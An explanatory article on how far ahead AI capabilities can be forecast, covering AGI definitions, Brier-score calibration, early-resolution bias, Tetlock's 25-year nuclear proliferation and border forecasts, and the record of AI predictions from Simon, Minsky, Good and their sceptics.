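# Long-range forecasting of AI: how far ahead the capabilities of AI systems can be predicted

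## What a long-range AI forecast claims and how it is scored

Long-range AI forecasting is the attempt to predict what AI systems will be able to do years or decades from now. The forecasters are mostly AI researchers answering surveys, entrants in forecasting tournaments, and analysts who extend past trends in computing power, spending or test scores. Governments, investors and the heads of AI laboratories use their forecasts to plan. A forecast's lead time is the number of years between when it is made and the date it is about. Existing forecasts have lead times from one year to nearly a century.

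Long-range AI forecasts disagree a great deal. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI system good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027. Half a year earlier, the typical expert on a standing panel expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) around 2050, assuming it arrives this century, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047, but did not reach a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation until 2116.

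Part of that spread is real disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but a lot of it comes from people forecasting different things in different forms.

### Four things to forecast

A forecast about AI can concern inputs, benchmark scores, the arrival of a broad milestone, or effects on the economy.

Inputs are the resources that go into AI: chips, electricity, money, and training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. They are the easiest target to count, but it can be unclear how to count them. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, gives the example of the price of computing, in operations per dollar. A forecast of that price has to specify whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two, and at what numerical precision. The value of a dollar is also unclear when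 a startup such as Inflection raises a billion dollars from Nvidia and Microsoft and then pays them a billion for chips and data centers. Even an accurate forecast of inputs does not predict what AI systems will be able to do.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems. Its results are fairly easy to check, but benchmarks become less useful over long lead times. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the policy research organization RAND, cites MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, as an example. In 2020 the language model GPT-3 scored about 43% on it. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86%, close to human experts. The leading models now score so close to the top that the test hardly separates them, so even a correct forecast of the MMLU score in 2040 would be useless.

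Forecasts of broad milestones such as AGI usually predict when the first system with a wide range of capabilities will exist. Effects on the economy come later, because companies have to put the system to use. In American manufacturing, as Sarma and colleagues note, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. Software spreads faster than wiring (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the delay for AI may be shorter. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

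Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, treat every economic forecast about AI as a joint forecast of what the systems can do and how they spread, and they asked about the two separately. The average economist in their study gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, yet most economists forecast growth near its historical trend. The experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about how very capable AI would affect it, and much less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive. A modest growth forecast is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster expects modest AI progress.

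### What counts as AGI

Sarma and colleagues list eight families of definition in use. Their own, which is close to the everyday one, covers systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. The word "most" makes this definition imprecise.

Grace and colleagues ask about two milestones instead of AGI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." They ask respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, to exclude tasks where being human is essential, such as sitting on a jury, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Full automation of labor is reached when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents put the two milestones 69 years apart, although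 they should fall close together, since machines that can do every task could presumably do every job.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, wrote a more exact definition of AGI for its expert panel. An AGI system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

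| Milestone | What machines must be able to do | Physical work | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, Sarma and colleagues | Most economically valuable work, at or above human level | Not specified | None stated |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | Beat 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | Left out | Five times human labor |
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Every task, better than human workers | Included | Cheaper than human labor |
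| Full automation of labor, Grace and colleagues | Every occupation, better than human workers | Included | Cheaper than human labor |
| Superhuman AI Researcher, Lifland and colleagues | Replace all of a company's human AI researchers | Not needed | None stated |

These differences are big enough to change whether a forecast is scored as right or wrong. If a system on sale in 2032 did all office work superbly but cost three times as much as a person and could not fix a sink, it would count as AGI under the panel's definition but fall far short of HLMI.

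### The forms a forecast can take

The simplest forecast gives a single date, such as AGI in 2030. It leaves out how sure the forecaster is, and a reader can't tell whether AGI arriving in 2033 would make the forecast nearly right or wrong.

A forecaster can also predict a value at a fixed date. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, by the end of the year. This measure, called the task time horizon, comes from the evaluation group METR and expresses a task's length as the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours. The institute also asked when the figure would reach eight hours, and the median expert gave an even chance that it would do so in 2030 or earlier. Both questions concern the same quantity, but scoring the answers works quite differently.

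An arrival-date distribution spreads probability over the years in which a milestone might come. Forecasters rarely specify the whole distribution. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the years by which the chance of a milestone having arrived would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half for the chance that it would arrive within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. They then fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

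The median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Treating these medians as one person's forecast, which is only roughly accurate, gives an overall chance of AGI by 2050 of 80% of 50%, or 40%, which rises above 50% only in the later 2050s. A headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

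The 2050 forecast is conditional, meaning that it holds only if something else does. Karger and colleagues found that the median respondent in every group they surveyed expected annual US growth of 2.5%, all things considered, but the experts' figure rose to around 4% when they assumed rapid AI progress by 2030. Conditional forecasts help people make decisions because they separate the consequences of AI progress from its likelihood. They also make it easier to excuse a miss. Lifland and colleagues forecast their automated researcher for 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", so if governments or companies do impose such a slowdown, the forecast goes unscored. People could also disagree about whether a given slowdown was substantial.

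### Calibration, the Brier score and baselines

Before a forecast can be scored, someone has to compare it with what happened, which forecasters call resolution. Many old forecasts are never resolved. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy looked for lessons in forecasts made ten or more years ahead. A 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion people in 2000 was easy to judge. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 was too vague to judge, because it was unclear whether a program that did very well on IQ tests and did nothing else would have counted.

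Most of the old forecasts also came without probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field that makes predictions for the following year and later grades them itself, doesn't give probabilities either. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025. This record is hard to judge without probabilities, because it would be bad for a forecaster who was 90% sure of each prediction but good for one who was 50% sure.

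The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% probability scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time.

Calibration is the match between probabilities and frequencies. If our forecaster says 90% on ten questions and nine of the events happen, she is well calibrated, and her average score is 0.09. If only seven happen, her average is 0.25, no better than if she had shrugged and said 50% throughout. In general, for a stated probability p and a true frequency q, the average score works out at

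(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The left-hand term is the penalty for poor calibration. The other is plain unpredictability, which no honesty about probabilities will remove.

A low score doesn't always show skill, since someone who forecasts only whether the sun will rise will get a very low one. Forecasters should therefore be compared with a baseline, a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues" that they must beat to show any skill. Baselines can be hard to beat. In a large 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, individual experts and superforecasters (people with top records in earlier tournaments) failed to beat either of those two rules, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

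Sempere points out that predicting "no change" has a particular flaw when the subject is rare, drastic events. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. For decades, a person who says 0% every year will have a better record than a person who correctly says 2%. If the catastrophe comes in year 50, about when one would expect it, the Brier scores add up to 1.00 for the person who said 0% and 0.98 for the one who said 2%, so their scores barely differ even after the catastrophe. "No AGI this year" is the same kind of forecast, and it has been right every year so far.

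### Why a date for AGI has no track record

Forecasting tournaments separate skill from luck by having forecasters answer many questions. AGI is a single event that, as Sarma and colleagues observe, hasn't happened, so no forecaster has a track record of predicting it.

Even the arrival of AGI would do little to show which forecasters had better judgment. Suppose Anna gives a 10% chance to AGI by 2030 and Ben gives 40%. If it arrives by then, Anna's Brier score is 0.81 and Ben's is 0.36, where lower is better. If it doesn't, she scores 0.01 and he scores 0.16. One of them scores better in each case, but neither result shows who had the better judgment, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Asking them about 2035 and 2040 as well would add little, because all the scores would still depend on the same event.

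A forecast about AGI also needs someone to judge whether AGI has arrived. The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2030; superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The institute's later panel relies on a majority vote of its own members. Both rules will produce a definite answer, which most definitions of AGI do not, but strictly speaking, forecasters are then predicting what Bostrom or the panelists will say.

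A forecaster who works on questions that close in three months can guess, check and improve many times, while someone forecasting 2045 gets a single try. Calibration on narrow questions about next year may not carry over to vague ones about 2045. Sempere worries that short-range experience could even mislead, because "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for questions that close within months but possibly a terrible one for questions that close in decades.

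### The bias of early resolution

One way around these problems is to forecast many smaller milestones and score each as it arrives, though the scoring itself can be wrong.

Scoring only the milestones that have already arrived can make a good forecast look too slow. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten milestones a median arrival date of 2040 and a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. Two arrive in 2026, as she expected. Only those two can be compared with their median dates so far, and both forecasts count as "too slow" because the milestones came 14 years before 2040. Any milestones she predicted too early are still open, and those errors can't show up before 2040. If only the two arrivals are scored, at the 20% she gave them, her Brier score is 0.64 (lower is better). If all ten are scored on whether they had arrived by the end of 2026, her score is 0.16, the best average anyone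 could expect if the true chance was 20%.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, formally analyzes this problem. It affects forecasts of events that can happen at any time, such as earthquakes or technological milestones, but not scheduled events, such as elections. Lehmann simulated 100,000 random events and a perfect forecaster who knew the exact chance of each. Whenever Lehmann checked the record before all the forecast deadlines had passed, the forecaster's probabilities looked too low.

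His real example is the US Geological Survey's 2008 forecast of earthquake probabilities in California over the next 30 years. In 2019 the Ridgecrest earthquakes, with magnitudes up to 7.1, struck an area where the survey had put the chance of a quake above magnitude 6.7 at less than 10%. It is too early to call the forecast a blunder, because areas that have been quiet so far could still have large earthquakes before the forecast period ends in 2038.

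The bias also appears in ordinary forecasting data, though to a lesser degree. Lehmann took 2,018 resolved yes-or-no events from Metaculus, a website that collects predictions from the public. Only 35 had resolved early, with their due dates still in the future. Including those 35 raised the frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. The distortion should be far worse for long-range AI questions, because nearly all of their due dates are still in the future.

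A question about when AI will reach a milestone tends to be scored early only if AI reaches it early, which makes AI seem to arrive sooner than forecasters expect. People already find that believable, and it may well be true. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred on four AI questions. One question asked for the year in which AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it could be scored because AI reached that level early, in July 2025. The other three asked how high models would score on a benchmark, which can be answered whether progress is fast or slow. Without the Olympiad question, the average rises only to about 12%. The forecasters did underestimate progress on those benchmarks, and early resolution explains little of their error.

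Lehmann's remedy is to exclude every question whose due date hasn't passed, even if the answer is already known. Over long lead times that can exclude almost every question, so he prefers to have forecasters give a probability for each year from the start. Anyone can then calculate, at any point, how many milestones should have arrived by then according to the forecasts.

Questions about a value at a fixed date avoid the bias because they close on that date however fast or slow progress has been, but the scorer has to wait until then. In the institute's spring 2026 survey, the public's median forecast for the longest task at the end of the year was 3 hours. On May 8, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Because this kind of record can only go up, a forecast that was too low can fail in May, while one that was too high can't fail before December 31.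 Counting failures before then would bring the bias back.

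## How well 10- to 25-year forecasts have done outside AI

Almost no long-range AI forecasts have reached their target dates, so the limited evidence on forecasts made ten or more years ahead has to come from other fields. One small study scored probabilities that people had given up to 25 years earlier. A few others checked old lists of technology predictions. A much larger study, of about a million forecasts, covers lead times from hours to years.

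### What *Expert Political Judgment* showed

*Expert Political Judgment*, a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, describes a project in which specialists gave probabilities for political and economic events. The specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields. On changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, they also had trouble beating the assumption that things would happen as often as before. Their accuracy fell as the lead time grew. Most of the forecasts looked only one to five years ahead, although people often cite Tetlock as having proved that expert forecasts are worthless beyond about five years.

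None of this shows that longer forecasts are worthless. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, point out that Tetlock's 2005 book had no data bearing directly on whether forecasting beyond three or five years is futile. They also deny that it showed experts to be no better than dart-throwing chimps, as critics of expertise often claim. Tetlock is partly to blame for the confusion, because he and Dan Gardner wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", which is easy to misread as "declined to chance". Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy, checked the 2005 scores and found a smaller gap in accuracy between short and long lead times than this claim had led him to assume.

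Muehlhauser also looked at Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, where most forecasts had lead times of one to six months. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly no better than chance at giving the right answer a probability above 50%. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and about as well as they did 125 days before closing. Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with their accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods, but the project can't show how accuracy changes between one year and ten.

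### Forecasts scored after 25 years

The project behind the 2005 book also included some 10- and 25-year questions, which nobody could fully score until 2022. Thirteen people answered them in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers on two subjects.

The first subject was nuclear proliferation. For each of 21 possible nuclear powers, participants gave the chance that it would officially declare itself nuclear-armed, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The second subject was whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation, and only the 1997 group answered its 40 questions.

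The researchers wanted subjects that change slowly, so they required that between 5% and 25% of cases change over 25 years. For the questions on nuclear proliferation, they left out countries such as Iceland and Fiji, which would have been too easy to predict. They included countries with active weapons programs, countries that had given theirs up, and others that plausibly had the means to build a bomb.

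India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists and India only on the first, so the answer was yes to five of the 42 questions (12%) over 25 years. The border changed in nine of the 40 border questions (23%), including those on the breakup of Sudan and the border between Russia and Ukraine.

| Subject and lead time | Share that happened | Brier score, always "no change" | Brier score, true base rate | Brier score, non-experts | Brier score, experts |
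|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Lower scores are better. The "true base rate" column is a demanding baseline because it assigns each question the actual frequency of events of that kind, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. The forecasters still beat it at 10 and 25 years on both subjects.

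On proliferation, the experts (people who had worked professionally on nuclear weapons) did clearly better than the rest, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Over 25 years, they gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. When experts put a country's chance above 50%, it was a false alarm 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

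Expertise on borders made no clear difference. The experts averaged 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092, a gap that could be due to chance. For the borders that did change within 25 years, experts had given change an average probability of only 37%.

Error also grew faster on borders, where the Brier score rose by about 0.005 for each extra year of lead time, compared with 0.002 on proliferation. Some of that rise would have happened without any loss of skill, because more borders change in 25 years than in 5. This makes the questions harder even for someone who knows the base rate, whose score rises from 0.09 to 0.17. Comparing the forecasters with that baseline is a fairer test. On borders, their error was about a third below the baseline at 5 and 10 years, but only about a tenth below it at 25. On proliferation, the experts' error was about two thirds below it at 10 years and half below it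 at 25. These figures are rough because they come from rounded scores, but they suggest that skill shrank with lead time on both subjects and had nearly disappeared on borders by 25 years.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear proliferation was much more predictable than border changes because the engineering needed for a bomb follows well-understood principles, while the politics of borders does not. They think one could reproduce most of the experts' proliferation forecasts by asking whether a country has an active weapons program, whether it feels that its existence is threatened, and whether alliances, sanctions or military strikes could stop it. One participant wrote in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but powerful forces deterred them, that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers, and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan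 tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea first did so in 2006.

The longer questions also tested whether people understood how risk adds up. If an event has a steady probability f in each period, its probability of happening at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

A 20% chance over five years therefore becomes 36% over ten and 67% over 25. Participants who gave at least 10% for the first five years mostly raised their answers too little for the longer periods. The proliferation experts came closest to the formula. Averaging many people's answers also helped, especially at 25 years, where much of the disagreement between forecasters seems to have been random error.

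### Why the 25-year result is fragile

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the study. It had only four proliferation experts in 1988 and 11 in 1997. Participants spent about a minute on each country and chose probabilities in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought a country had a 4% chance had to answer zero. Of all the answers, 65% were zero. The researchers had also picked topics that would give forecasters a fair chance. They attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history."

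The proliferation result also depends on only three countries. The statistical test treats 126 combinations of country, survey year and lead time as independent, though Pakistan accounts for six of them (three lead times in each of two years). The experts probably did know more than the others, but the test understates the uncertainty about their advantage.

To see how much the ranking depended on luck, the researchers rescored the forecasts against histories that could have happened. Counting Iran as a nuclear power from 2008 slightly increased the experts' advantage. Adding a nuclear war changed the results much more. In the 1997 group, proliferation experts had put the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the others had said 13% and 18%. No such war happened, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out in the first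 ten years, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the non-experts.

Their record doesn't help with the more distant future either. Both groups gave nuclear war about a 30% chance within 50 years and a 40% chance within 100, so trusting the experts more would barely change the forecast.

Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to the scores and extended them to 50 and 100 years. In these projections, the forecasters do no better than a coin flip (a Brier score of 0.25) on the border questions just after 50 years, but still beat a coin flip on the proliferation questions after 100 years. The projections deserve little weight because they extend a curve from three lead times and because 0.25 is very easy to beat when events are rare. Answering 0% to every proliferation question would have scored 0.12 after 25 years.

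### What old technology forecasts can teach

Forecasts of new technology are closer in subject to AI, and many are old enough to check. Muehlhauser searched for large-scale studies of their accuracy and found only a few. Albright (2002) checked a list of innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had published in 1967. Fye and colleagues (2013) and Kott and Perconti (2018) carried out other reviews. Open Philanthropy also paid the team behind the 2013 study for a follow-up on long-range forecasts, which Mullins completed in 2018.

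Muehlhauser argues convincingly that the share of correct predictions in studies like these does not show how accurate long-range technology forecasting is.

Vague wording makes some forecasts hard to score, as with the "high-IQ machines" of 1964. Another forecast from that year was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether it counts as correct can depend on how the scorer interprets "wide access". The early internet qualifies if the phrase means thousands of people, but the forecast was far too early if it means billions.

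A precisely worded forecast can still be hard to check. One made in 1967 put the US population aged 14 or over in 2000 at about 232 million. Mullins's study found two sources to check it against, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted people from age 15. Government agencies and other record keepers change what they measure, so a forecaster in 1967 couldn't have known which statistics would exist in 2000.

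The forecasts also usually have no fair baseline to be compared with. Fye and Mullins both compared the forecasts they assessed with a model of random guessing, but Muehlhauser didn't find either comparison convincing. Most of the forecasts don't include probabilities. The forecasters often had little reason to try hard, because nobody had a concrete plan to check their answers. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, even the people who wrote and funded the best-known forecasting exercises never went back to score them.

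Another problem with Mullins's study is that it treats every forecast as a claim that something will first happen in about a certain year. This works for an invention but not for a statistic. One of the forecasts, from 1987, said that 52.0% of German women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. If the share had passed 52% in 1988 and kept rising, the forecast would have been wrong about 1990, but Mullins's method would have counted it as only two years off. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, though he thinks other researchers could reuse its collection of forecasts.

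AI has made old predictions much easier to collect. The Prediction Archive, a public database, uses AI to find and score tens of thousands of them going back decades. The economist Alex Tabarrok found that he was its top-ranked individual, but in *The Prediction Archive* (Tabarrok 2026) he still advises readers to treat the numbers with caution, because some of the "predictions" seem to be comments on events at the time. People rank higher for being right often and for making many predictions. As he describes it, the ranking does not adjust for how hard the predictions were, so it has the same baseline problem as the older studies.

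### A million forecasts with shorter lead times

The largest study of calibration avoids most of these problems, because its forecasts were probabilities and its questions had rules for settling them. A team led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University published it in October 2026 in *PNAS*, a journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They analyzed 1,014,122 forecasts made over ten years on Metaculus and three prediction markets, Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability.

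The forecasts were very well calibrated overall. Across platforms and many subjects, events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, according to the abstract quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026).

The forecasts were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a news report in Russian. For a one-year contract, that is nine months before the end. Accuracy improved as the event approached, mainly because participants got better at telling which events would happen. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, went further and suggested that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed."

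This is good evidence about forecasts on questions that close within months, and perhaps within a few years, but not about 25-year forecasts, because the data cover only a decade. Forecasters can also be well calibrated without knowing which outcomes are more likely than others. A forecaster in 1997 who somehow knew that 12% of the suspected countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and gave each of them a 12% chance, would have been close to perfectly calibrated, even though she rated Sweden as likely to acquire them as North Korea.

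Technology was one of the exceptions to the good calibration: the platforms overestimated the chance of technology events, NEWSru.co.il reports. They also overestimated events in military conflicts and international relations, and underestimated those connected with elections. Lehmann's early-resolution bias can't explain the technology result, since it makes forecasts look too low and these were too high. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament made the opposite mistake about AI, giving low probabilities to benchmark scores that models later reached. Both findings can be true because technology is a broad category, but it would be a mistake to lower AI forecasts just because technology forecasts in general tend to be too high.

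### Which of these cases resemble AI

Nuclear proliferation probably has the most in common with AI. Both involve difficult engineering and large facilities that few organizations can afford. A proliferation expert in 1997 could ask which countries had active weapons programs, much as an analyst today can ask which companies are building the biggest data centers.

But the bomb had existed since 1945, and the proliferation questions were about who would get it next. The closest AI equivalent is the question of how long other companies or countries will take to match the leader's current capabilities. The 25-year results are mildly encouraging about such forecasts. They are much less relevant to whether anyone will build AGI by 2050, which is more like asking in 1920 whether anyone would build an atomic bomb by 1945.

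Political decisions about AI look more like the border questions. Predicting whether governments will impose a long slowdown requires predicting elections, crises and negotiations, and experts on borders had no advantage at predicting similar things. These decisions matter to capability forecasts too, because a slowdown could delay a technically feasible system. The arrival of AGI could abruptly reverse the ranking of the people who forecast it, as a nuclear war could have done in the 1997 survey.

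The biggest difference from AI forecasting is how fast the subject changes. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that rarely change, so "no change" was a reasonable baseline. It would have been a terrible forecast of MMLU scores between 2020 and 2023, and people who forecast AI tend to assume that a trend will continue.

In 1960, three researchers published an equation in *Science* that predicted the world's population would become infinite on November 13, 2026. The equation did better than most demographers for decades before it failed, according to *יום הדין שלא הגיע* ("The Doomsday That Did Not Come") by the science journalist Avi Blizovsky (2026). The equation assumed that growth would keep getting faster, but people began having fewer children. Its accuracy in the early decades gave no indication of when that would happen. Someone extending a trend in AI for 20 years likewise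 needs some reason besides the trend's past success to think it will last that long.

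## Predictions about AI from the 1950s to the 2010s and what happened

People have been predicting AI for about seventy years, so some long-range forecasts can now be checked. Most gave a date without a probability, and many of the dates passed without the predicted machine being built. But the best-known failures come from a handful of people, and at least one famous prediction may never have been made.

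### Simon and Newell's four predictions

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, pioneers of AI, made four predictions for the next ten years in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon had delivered the paper as a banquet speech in November 1957, so the predictions came due in November 1967.

| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will "be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition" | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
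| A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1996 at the earliest, and clearly by 2026 |
| A computer will write music that critics accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | No agreed date |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about them | Has not happened |

Simon had some grounds for confidence. According to the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020), he told his audience that one computer already played a fair game of checkers, another designed small electric motors, and a third composed music. But his chess prediction took 40 years to come true instead of ten.

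Many early researchers also believed that a program that played great chess would capture the core of human intelligence. Deep Blue played great chess but could do nothing else, so even an exact prediction of its 1997 victory would have been little help in predicting when to expect a generally intelligent machine.

The dates when the other predictions came true depend on how strictly one judges them. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. That counts if the problem was important enough and if "discover" includes proving something people had already guessed. The Riemann hypothesis, proved with AI in November 2026, is certainly important enough. Simon mentioned in the speech that a "competent judge" had found one computer's compositions aesthetically interesting, so a generous judge could say the music prediction had nearly come true before he made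 it.

In an email published in Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called all four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again. His view is defensible if forecasters get credit for what machines will eventually do, but the predictions would have been of little use to anyone planning for 1967.

### Simon, Minsky and Good on general intelligence

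Simon also wrote, in a 1960 essay, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." People often date the prediction to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. No machine could do all human work by 1980, when the twenty years ended, and none can now.

Muehlhauser (2016) found many old AI predictions and read them in context. He doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, including some manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face service. Comparative advantage means being relatively better at something. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still leave the typing to him, because her time is worth more in the operating room. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, thinks Simon's predictions about how people and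 machines would divide work have held up remarkably well.

The context suggests that Simon wasn't predicting HLMI, which requires machines to do everything more cheaply than people. But people could keep jobs that machines were able to do, just as the secretary keeps his job even though the surgeon types better. The context therefore doesn't narrow Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do, and that claim was wrong.

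In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, in *Life* magazine as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. Minsky may never have said this. He denied it, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation made up. Another researcher, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a Stanford robot was almost ready to explore the moon, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

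Minsky later claimed that at the time he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent machine would take four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing that view is from 1981. Minsky did write in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved." If a generation is 30 years, that prediction had failed by 1997, so he was much too optimistic even if Darrach invented the quotation.

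The mathematician I. J. Good revised his forecast several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2," or until about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he chose 1978. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever," and thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one in the twentieth century. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years.

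Good's forecasts were all wrong, but he at least expressed uncertainty. If "more probable than not" meant 60%, his 1965 forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36. Minsky wrote in 1967 that he was "convinced." If that meant 95%, his forecast gets a much worse score of 0.90.

### What the sceptics got right and wrong

Some sceptics predicted the next few decades much better. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, said in 1961 that computers were bad at pattern recognition, judgment and insight. He suspected that translating languages and recognizing patterns would need a new kind of computer, in which no single component had a simple job that could be described. In 1963 he expected that imitating the brain's nerve cells would not produce spectacular results for a decade or two, unless neurophysiology made a breakthrough.

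Today's neural networks are a lot like what Shannon described, since what they have learned is spread over billions of numbers. He was less right about the hardware, because these networks run on digital chips. He also thought that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came, and that forecast held for at least half a century.

Others thought they had found permanent limits on what computers could do. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that translation needs intuition, which a computer can't have. Computers now translate well, whether or not they have intuition. In 1966 an American advisory committee made the safer claim that there was no machine translation of general scientific text and "none is in immediate prospect." That was correct, and the later success of machine translation doesn't contradict it, because the claim covered only the near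 future.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's forecast is harder to grade. His 1965 report for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the field was close to its limits because human intelligence doesn't work by following explicit rules. Muehlhauser, who had expected the report to be weak, concluded after reading it that Dreyfus had been largely correct about the AI methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers hardly responded at the time, and when they did they often misrepresented him.

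Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a digital computer programmed with the methods of the day. Many of these claims are false if read literally, since digital computers now recognize images, hold conversations and cope with ambiguous language. In 1967 a chess program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus. His claims were much more accurate about the methods he seems to have had in mind, because the programs that eventually handled language learned from examples instead of following rules that people had written.

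In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill gave the British government a bleak assessment of AI, which led the government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves problems by trying possibilities soon has too many to try, since ten choices at each of 20 steps make 10²⁰ combinations. This did limit the programs of 1973. Deep Blue overcame it in chess by searching very fast and using good rules for judging positions, and later programs learned which moves were worth considering. Lighthill also dismissed the general-purpose robot as a mirage, and that doubt has held up for much longer.

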